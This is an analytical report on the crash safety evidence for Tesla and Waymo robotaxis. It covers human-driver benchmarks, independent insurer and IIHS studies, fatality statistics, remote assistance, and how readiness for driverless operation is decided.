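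A headline about Cybercab crashes can easily combine supervised and driverless ones. Loynds reports eight crashes within two months of the car's public launch, but only four involved driverless cars. The other four, in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa, involved test versions with steering wheels, pedals and a human supervisor. One of the driverless cars was rear-ended in traffic, which is weak evidence of how well it drives.

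Crash reports also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. On October 9, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency had no reports of related crashes or injuries. The allegation is unproven, but a car could speed past schools for a long time before hitting a child. Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect reports of traffic violations and similar events, along with each company's mileage.

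### The 10-million-mile announcement

Musk has used Tesla's growing mileage to claim victory over Waymo. When Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in one October week, more than Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 driverless miles in Austin, he wrote that it "was never a real contest". Lambert pointed out that Waymo's average came from April to June, and that across all its cities Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week, seven times Tesla's best week.

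On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari could not establish whether the total included supervised rides or testing before the paid service began (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

If all 10 million miles were driverless, Tesla must have driven about 6.9 million of them in the six and a half weeks after October 18. That is an average of nearly 1.1 million a week, almost twice its best week until then. This is possible, since its Austin mileage had just risen 30 percent in a week. If the total also includes the miles with monitors and California drivers, Tesla would have needed only about 750,000 a week.

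Tesla's earlier figures are consistent with either reading. At the benchmark of 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 28 over 10 million miles, so a low count over that distance would be impressive. But until Tesla says how many of the miles were driverless, nobody can tell how much the monitors contributed to the result.

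## Driverless crash records compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven nearly 90 times as many driverless miles as Tesla had by mid-October. Waymo's crash record is difficult to judge because doing so requires estimating how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance on the same streets.

### Building the human benchmark

An analyst first has to choose a kind of crash that both records cover. Until June 2025, the Standing General Order required companies to report any physical contact, while police records of human drivers omit most minor collisions. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Its main comparisons therefore use crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death. Waymo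 also leaves out reports in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data would not count the car in those cases either.

The two crash rates must also use the same units. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, yet it would look twice as bad compared with one crash in 200 miles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, warns that researchers often compare a fleet's crash rate with the lower figure.

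Waymo then restricts the human data to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties it serves. A county average can still be misleading because passenger demand determines where robotaxis drive. So Waymo divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. After its service spread across San Francisco, this weighting put the human benchmark more than 30 percent above the county average.

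The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. Waymo uses NHTSA's estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, and divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47 percent. This national estimate may not fit every city. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's researchers found that human crash rates are generally higher late at night, although Chen and Shladover considered night driving an advantage. If Waymo does more of its driving at night than the public does, the human benchmark is probably too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

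The choice of area changes the result most. Teoh and colleagues built their own benchmarks from police reports. Like Waymo's, these benchmarks count crashed vehicles and exclude freeways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, supported the study.

| City | IIHS study: human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's figure divided by IIHS's |
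|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 6.71 | 5.2 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain the whole difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, they still differ by a factor of about 3.6 after the correction is removed. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the city itself, and Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busiest parts. The two benchmarks also use different years and mileage estimates, which may account for some of the gap.

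San Francisco strongly affects Waymo's overall result because it accounts for 30 percent of the driverless miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. Replacing Waymo's San Francisco figure with IIHS's, corrected for unreported crashes, would reduce the overall improvement from 82 percent to about 71 percent.

A much harsher test uses IIHS's figures in all four cities without any correction. This compares every injury crash that Waymo reports with only those that human drivers report to the police. Waymo's cars would still have about 54 percent fewer injury crashes, so the choice of benchmark changes the size of the improvement without eliminating it.

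### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles consist of 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The crash counts below are derived from the crash reductions that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
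|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |

With 183 injury crashes, chance alone could make the first reduction vary only from about 79 to 85 percent. The uncertainty in the benchmark is larger.

The 95 percent reduction is based on three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Even so, the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 percent, because human drivers would have had many more crashes. But such a small count is sensitive to how crashes are recorded. A crash is included only if Waymo obtains a police report that describes someone as killed or incapacitated. Teoh and colleagues, using the companies' own injury ratings, found two driverless Waymo crashes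 with serious injuries by the end of 2024, and two fatal crashes followed in 2025. That would make four crashes rather than three. Police may have judged one of the injuries less severe, or Waymo may not have obtained the report. Four crashes would put the reduction at 93 percent, and six would put it at 90.

Waymo took its method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by its own researchers covering 56.7 million miles. The researchers sorted crashes into 11 types, which shows where the improvement comes from. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and the figures through June 2026 show the same pattern.

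| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96 percent |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48 percent |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 percent |
| Sideswipe or lane change | 68 | 12 | 82 percent |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59 percent |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82 percent |

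Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have happened at intersections. Rear-end crashes fell least and make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. In most of these rear-end crashes, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered serious enough to report to the police, the Waymo car was in front in 13 and behind in two.

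Waymo's earlier studies had too few crashes to support detailed comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles through October 2023. That was about three crashes, so the true rate could have been from 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles. The later rate of 0.67 is well within that range, so the increase does not show that the cars got worse.

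### Evidence from insurers

Waymo paid for and wrote up all the results above. The IIHS study by Teoh and Kidd is more independent, but it relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and both researchers had previously worked with Waymo employees on a checklist of good practice for such studies.

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records covering all companies from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes during manual driving, and incidents that were off public roads or not real crashes, which left 736. The three researchers judged from each description whether a human driver would have reported the crash to the police. They did this instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Two of them had to agree, and all three discussed any disagreements.

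Researchers judged 159 crashes reportable or possibly reportable. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these over 50.0 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. The driverless rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent. The researchers were confident that 25 of the 64 crashes were reportable, and counting only those would make the driverless rate 88 percent lower.

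These judgments are subjective, so the researchers checked them against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68 percent of the crashes they had called reportable, 42 percent of the possible ones and 16 percent of those they had rejected. They concluded that their count was more likely too high than too low. But 16 percent of the rejected group is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. This does not prove that the count was too low, because police may respond more readily to a crash involving a robotaxi. Even if it was, raising Waymo's crashes in proportion would reduce the improvement only to about 64 percent.

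Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, where IIHS's benchmark includes quieter places around the bay. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes. Across all four cities, Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, based on 14 crashes. It is unknown whether another seven crashes caused injuries.

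Swiss Re and Waymo followed their earlier study of insurance claims with one covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Employees of both companies wrote it, and Waymo published it. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 28 injury claims over that distance at the earlier study's benchmark of 1.11 per million miles, so a 92 percent reduction means Waymo had about two. With so few claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be as small as about 74 percent.

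The three sources use different definitions, so their percentages measure different quantities. They share some weaknesses, such as relying on Waymo's mileage, but insurance claims do not depend on what drivers tell the police or on how researchers read crash descriptions. An error in one method is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement in all three.

### Objections to the comparison

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, published in Bloomberg, Zipper (2026) argued that the evidence was still too weak to settle the question. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that outsiders lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, which discloses that its author's wife works at Google, replied that anyone can download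 Waymo's crash data. Journalists at Understanding AI regularly check how Waymo classifies its crashes and have occasionally found errors. Liu's complaint about the lack of independent analysis was stronger in January 2026 than after the IIHS study came out in July.

Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its injury rate will be lower even if it crashes just as often. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those caused an injury or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with someone aboard. If crashes involving empty cars had caused injuries as often as the others, the 81 percent reduction in injury crashes would fall to roughly 74 percent. Waymo notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the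 car, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82 percent, about as much as injury crashes.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is reasonable for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but it sets a low standard for a machine, which cannot get drunk. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the average driver does not make a system "safe". Goodall has estimated crash rates for a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, but public data do not show how many miles such people drive. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent below theirs.

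Excluding older cars from the human benchmark only slightly reduces Waymo's advantage in the Swiss Re study. The study included a second benchmark limited to human-driven vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which tend to have better safety equipment. Against these, Waymo's reduction was 86 percent for property damage claims and 90 percent for injury claims, according to Waymo (2024). Both figures are two percentage points below the reductions against the whole population.

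IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) raises a more serious problem. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and other companies do not have to publish theirs. A company can publish its miles while the results are good and stop when they are not, so the public record may contain only the better fleets. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that companies announce their benchmarks and the crashes they will count before they have many miles, which would leave less room to choose flattering comparisons later. Early announcements would not guard against wrong mileage, but Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to erase the 82 percent reduction.

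Liu also objected that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on highways and faster main roads. Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this by excluding freeways and using local streets, but speed limits on surface streets also vary. In the IIHS data, at least 19 percent of the human drivers' crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. Crashes on faster roads are more likely to injure someone, so a benchmark that includes those roads probably makes Waymo's record look somewhat better than it should.

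None of these results apply to freeways, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven too few miles there for a useful comparison. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways, so the results exclude a substantial part of ordinary driving.

### What can be said about deaths

Zipper counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars by the time the fleet had driven about 127 million miles. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, one of them a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and then a different car hit and killed the rider. There is nothing in either account to suggest that the Waymo caused the death.

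Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by two and got one fatality per 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of one per 80 million. This comparison makes the mistake about units described above. Raifman's figure counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo car, while the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. The Argument calculates that an average human-driven vehicle is in a fatal crash once every 56 million miles. By that measure, Waymo did slightly better than human drivers.

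Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. That gives Waymo a third of a death for the three-vehicle crash in Tempe and a seventh for the seven-vehicle crash in San Francisco, or about 0.5 in total. At the national average, human drivers would have had about 1.6 over the same distance. Both methods are consistent, but two crashes are too few to conclude much from either.

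IIHS's data provide a more local benchmark. Human drivers in the four urban areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would average about six over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, but it counted three serious crashes through June 2026. If those three include both known fatal crashes, at most one more fatal crash can be in the count.

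A fleet as deadly as those drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time, and two or fewer about 6 percent. The record therefore favors Waymo, but not with 95 percent confidence. Reaching that level would take about 286 million miles with two fatal crashes, or about 352 million with three. Using RAND's benchmark would take about twice as many miles, because its human death rate is about half as high. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

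The reductions in serious injuries and airbag deployments make fewer deaths likely, since crashes violent enough to kill usually also cause serious injuries and set off airbags. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations support the same conclusion, but they depend on Waymo's models and cover only crashes that human drivers cause, so they cannot reveal fatal errors that only an automated system would make.

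### What a crash rate leaves out

In November 2026, Fortune reported that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

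These events add nothing to the crash rate. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it would exclude them even if someone had been hurt. But workers on foot may be standing in a closed lane, and a car that enters one at freeway speed could kill several of them. The lack of injuries may be due more to who happened to be there than to how the system handles closures.

By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops. An earlier recall, in December 2025, concerned a pattern of cars driving past stopped school buses. This is dangerous even when no child is there, because children may be crossing the road when a bus stops. In the same month, many Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco intersections when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Zipper also describes driverless cars driving into floodwater and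 through an active crime scene.

The Argument replies that such cases matter only in proportion to how often they happen, and that the injury record already reflects their combined effect. That is right for common errors, because if Waymo's cars often drove into danger, more people would have been hurt over 271 million miles. It is less convincing for rare situations that could injure many people at once, because the injury rate doesn't change if the few that occur happen to end without injuries. The power cut also showed that one situation can affect many cars in a fleet at once.

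Very different crashes can also count the same in injury rates. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. It counts the same as a crash in which a driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi and suffers a minor neck injury. Investigators can ask whether a careful person would have slowed down sooner, but nobody can tell that from the injury rate.

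These gaps support Markey and Blumenthal's request that NHTSA collect reports of traffic violations and similar events. Such events are more common than serious injuries, so reports of them can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

### Other companies, cities and software

Waymo's results provide no evidence about how safely another company's cars drive. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox because they lacked matching mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal reports, but it compares the mix of crash types instead of their frequency. It can show whether an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether the fleet crashes too often.

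The results are a better guide to other cities served by Waymo, but they cover only five of the areas where it operates. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the results don't show how the cars will perform in a Denver winter. Early figures for a new city can also be very unreliable. In Austin, the IIHS study found no improvement, but it had data on only 555,000 driverless miles and two crashes, too few to be conclusive. Waymo's own comparison, which used a different method, found 84 percent fewer injury crashes there after 21 million miles.

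Waymo's total also combines many software versions. Koopman says companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent driving makes up most of the total.

The record allows a rough check on whether Waymo's performance has changed. Simulations by Schwall and colleagues implied that its 2019 software, without a safety driver, would have had about 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles around Phoenix, almost the same as the current human benchmark there of 1.32. Waymo's actual driverless rate in Phoenix through June 2026 was 0.30, so either the software has improved greatly or the simulations were too pessimistic.

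Driverless miles provide more direct evidence. An example on Waymo's site lists 34 airbag crashes over an earlier total of 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles. By 271.3 million miles the count was about 80, so the 200 million miles in between had about 46, or 0.23 per million. The human benchmark barely changed, from 1.65 to 1.61 crashes per million miles, which suggests that easier streets do not explain the fall. The drop is too large to be due to chance, although Waymo does sometimes revise its counting rules.

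This trend gives some reason to expect the next version to be at least as good, but it cannot rule out a bad update. Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough before each release, without treating its crash record as proof, and uses the record afterward to check that decision.

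## Remote help and restricted operation in driverless miles

Nobody in the car could take over during Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, but people outside it still affected the driving. Remote staff answered queries that the software sent in uncertain situations, and the company chose the streets, hours and weather in which its cars drove. Remote help and these limits can each lower the crash rate without any improvement in the system's driving.

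### What people outside the car can do

In remote assistance, staff answer a question or suggest a path while the system still does the driving. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how they use such staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. In a typical case described in Motional's reply, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup area, stops, and sends an agent a proposed plan. The agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The system carries out the maneuver only if it judges the maneuver safe.

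Remote help is too slow to prevent a crash that is already developing. Signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's American staff, but Waymo says the whole exchange, including the agent's time to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds". At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 220 feet in five seconds. Waymo says it did not design requests for remote help to avoid collisions in real time. An agent's answer can still prevent a later crash, for example by sending a car around a closed lane instead of into it.

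In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link. Delay matters much more here because the person is reacting to an out-of-date picture. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about 13 feet in that time.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. They cannot take over a robotaxi heading for a pedestrian at 40 mph, but they can prevent a collision by moving a stranded car out of traffic. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. Staff can prompt the car to move out of the lane at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had used this only in training.

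Remote stopping takes a single command, so it could in principle work in an emergency. Motional's agents can direct a car to stop safely, for instance at an emergency scene. Signals from its cars take about 300 milliseconds to reach the agent, and signals back take about 80. In the Tempe crash, an attentive operator had two to four seconds to react, and these delays would have used about 0.4 seconds of that. The remaining time might still have been enough, but only if the agent had been watching that car then. Waymo's agents do not watch cars continuously, and Zoox's give guidance only after a car asks for it.

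Staff may follow close behind a driverless car in another car. If they can stop it by radio, they can act without the delay of a cellular video link, although the driverless car blocks part of their view. Such a mile still counts as driverless, but as evidence it is closer to a mile with a safety monitor who has only a stop button. Staff who cannot stop the car cannot prevent a first impact, but they can reach the scene quickly and keep other traffic away.

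### What companies have disclosed

The table combines the seven replies with later answers that the companies gave to Markey's staff.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to staff, 80 back |
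| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |

Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote agents work in the Philippines, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of Waymo's agents work there, and they hold Philippine driver's licenses. Markey's office objects to the longer delay and to the lack of American licenses. The delay is a weak objection to remote assistance, because an extra tenth of a second matters little when an exchange lasts several seconds. The licensing objection is stronger, because an agent who misunderstands an American road rule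 can give a wrong answer. Waymo says it trains these agents on local rules and has a team in the United States handle emergencies.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles get remote help. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding the system's performance, and said that the rate per mile had fallen and that cars resolve most questions before an agent answers. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. That share would also have fallen if the number of such cases had stayed the same while other requests increased.

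Cruise was more open. In November 2023 it told CNBC that its driverless cars received remote help every four to five miles, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said they received it for 2 to 4 percent of driving time in complex city traffic. Those figures describe another company's system three years ago, so they are not an estimate for today's fleets.

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, or fewer cars per agent if some were parked. A commentator quoted by Human Progress concludes that the system must handle the vast majority of situations without human help. The commentator contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles.

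The ratio rules out remote control of the whole fleet, but not frequent requests to agents. Seventy agents together work 11,760 hours a week. The fleet drives over 4 million miles in that time, or about 340 miles per agent hour. If each request took an agent 30 seconds and agents were never idle, they could answer one request for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The true rate is probably well below this, because agents are sometimes idle and some of them deal with collisions and the police. Many requests are also unrelated to driving, such as checking whether a rider has left the car dirty.

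### Remote drivers in Tesla's crash reports

Federal crash reports show that remote operators were driving some of Tesla's robotaxis when they crashed. Tesla withheld its crash descriptions until May 2026, when it released 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes them all. In July 2025, a car in Austin failed to move forward and its safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also describes these two crashes.

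The third was in Houston in May 2026. A car had stopped on a dead-end street and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while the remote operator was trying to recover it. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) notes that this was the first report in which Tesla listed the driver as "Remote". By November, Motorhead had counted five such crashes, three of them since Tesla began removing monitors in January, and had found none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

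Crash reports contain only crashes, so every remote intervention they describe ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Nobody can tell whether five crashes is a bad record without knowing how many times Tesla's staff have driven cars remotely.

These crashes also complicate Tesla's totals. The fence crash, in which a remote driver was in control, caused one of the two injuries recorded with monitors aboard. If all three of the crashes since January are among the 24 that Motorhead attributes to driverless cars, leaving them out would lower Tesla's driverless rate from about 12 to 10.5 crashes per million miles. Analysts should leave out remotely driven crashes when measuring the software but include them when measuring the taxi service. They have to read the descriptions to find these crashes, because Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five and identified the remote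 driver in the relevant data field in only three.

### Does help from staff belong in the record?

Remote staff affect a driverless record much as safety drivers affect a supervised one, but remote staff usually act before danger develops. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, and its cars act on advice from staff once every 50 miles, or 20,000 times per million miles. If one of those 20,000 pieces of advice prevents an injury crash, the same cars would have two injury crashes per million miles if they had to guess instead.

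The companies' main reply is that a car would not normally have to guess, because one that gets no answer should wait or pull over. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody responds, and Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if the connection fails. This makes the system much less dependent on remote staff than a test car is on its safety driver. But a stationary car can be a hazard in a fast lane, and if staff nearly always answer within seconds, the crash record contains little evidence about long waits.

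Remote staff can also cause errors. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven companies say their systems would reject unsafe advice. A system can do that when its sensors detect an obstacle in the suggested path, but it has little basis for detecting a wrong answer when it requested help because it could not interpret the scene.

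The opposing view is that the right thing to measure is the service as deployed, including its remote staff. Passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the whole operation, and it makes no difference to them whether software or a remote agent kept them safe. Remote staff also stay on after launch, whereas developers plan to remove the safety driver, so supervised miles are evidence about a temporary arrangement.

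This argument is persuasive for judging whether a robotaxi service injures fewer people than human drivers do, but it supports a forecast only if the level of remote help stays the same. If Waymo doubled its fleet without hiring more agents or making its cars ask for help less often, the cars would wait longer for answers. A single event can also briefly overload the agents. If 500 cars asked for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about four minutes to answer them all. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 was the kind of event that could produce such a queue.

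Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy, and Waymo moves work between remote-help centers if one fails. Such measures help keep a driverless record relevant as a fleet grows. They would not make the record relevant to a privately owned car with the same software but no remote staff, or to an area with poor cellular coverage.

### Choosing the streets, hours and weather

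A company also influences its crash rate by deciding where its cars go. Waymo puts the injury crash rate for human drivers at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet that always had half the human rate on the same streets would have about 0.98 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 3.36 in San Francisco.

| Share of miles in Phoenix | Fleet's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers with the same mix of miles |
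|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.17 | 4.33 |
| 90 percent | 1.21 | 2.43 |

Moving miles to Phoenix cuts the fleet's crash rate by 44 percent, although the software is unchanged. Against a fixed benchmark of 3.77, the fleet would seem to improve from 43 to 68 percent better than human drivers. The last column shows the correct figure, 50 percent better, in both cases, which is why Waymo adjusts its benchmark for location.

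Adjusting for location does not account for weather. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on dry roads and eight in heavy rain, and drive a tenth of their miles in heavy rain. A fleet that drives exactly as well as they do but parks whenever it rains heavily would have a rate of 4, compared with their average of 4.4, and so would look 9 percent safer. Some of its usual passengers would ride with human drivers in the rain, so part of the risk would move to other cars.

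Withdrawing driverless cars from a difficult place is like a safety driver's takeover, but made in advance. When Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides in November 2026, it prevented further errors at freeway construction sites, but it also stopped collecting driverless evidence about them. A company that withdraws from a junction where its cars keep making mistakes will probably see its crash rate fall, and an outsider could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in its software.

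Keeping a system out of places it cannot handle is reasonable because it protects people, but the resulting driverless miles are evidence of readiness only for the conditions where the system is allowed to drive. Tesla's fleet in Houston in mid-2026 was an extreme case of restriction, with three active cars in a tiny service area, according to tracking data cited by Electrek.

### What to publish beside a driverless total

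Waymo treats how often its cars request remote help as a trade secret, on the grounds that it would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. Yearly totals would reveal much less than the detailed logs Markey asked for. May Mobility objects that companies measure requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. The history of California's disengagement reports supports that objection. A ranking by requests per mile could also encourage companies to make their cars request help less often than they should. Common definitions and a breakdown by type of request would reduce both problems.

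A company that announces a driverless total should publish the following with it:

- how many of the miles had a following car, and whether its staff could stop the vehicle
- how often staff drove vehicles remotely, and over what distance
- requests for help per 1,000 miles, separating questions about driving from matters such as cleanliness, with the share in which staff changed what the car did
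- typical and worst times from a request to an answer, since signal delay is only a small part of the wait
- the number of staff on duty and of cars on the road at the same hours
- how often a car lost its connection or got no answer, and where it stopped
- every crash that followed remote advice or happened during remote driving
- miles by type of road, speed limit, hour and weather
- the dates on which the company added or withdrew streets, hours or weather conditions, with the reasons

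Even with Waymo's published mileage and crash data, outsiders cannot compare crash rates before and after a change in staffing or in the weather its cars are allowed to drive in.

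## How developers and regulators decide to remove the driver

Someone has to approve a company's first driverless launch before the company has any driverless record. That decision can draw only on supervised miles, simulations, closed-course tests and an argument about how the car would behave without a safety driver. Later launches are easier to approve because the developer can cite driverless miles from elsewhere, but those miles are weaker evidence for a new vehicle model or a harder kind of road.

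Waymo and California's regulators both ask whether driverless operation would create an "unreasonable" risk. This standard accepts that some crashes will happen, as they do with any road vehicle, but does not specify how many would be unreasonable.

### Waymo's readiness method

Waymo had driven only 74,000 driverless miles when it described its method in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. It judged the software on three abilities: avoiding crashes, completing trips without a human driver and obeying the rules of the road. Completing trips matters because a car that stops whenever it is unsure may rarely hit anything, but it will strand its passengers and block traffic.

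The method starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how the vehicle could cause harm and design it to prevent or limit that harm. This includes preparing a response to each type of hardware fault. Waymo sets performance requirements for the brakes and steering, both in normal operation and after a fault, and checks them on closed courses and on the road.

Waymo tests driving behavior by running the system through scenarios chosen for the risks of the place where it will operate. Waymo also runs "simulated deployments", which estimate how the system would perform over a large amount of ordinary driving. Some of these replay recorded trips on a computer. Others combine supervised driving with simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over.

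Developers can combine supervised driving, simulation and closed-course tests. In Phoenix, for example, supervised driving and simulation revealed a pattern of right-turn collisions, four of which Waymo predicted. Engineers could then repeat the maneuver in a simulator or on a closed course, with different speeds and gaps, until a new version of the software handled it.

Waymo makes a separate decision for each combination of vehicle, operating domain and use. It reviews the results in a set order and then applies "careful safety and engineering judgment", looking most closely when it plans to remove the operator. A board of safety, engineering and product executives approves new activities. Judgment is hard to avoid when the evidence ranges from brake tests to predicted crash rates. But outsiders cannot repeat the process, and the decision-makers work for a company that wants to launch.

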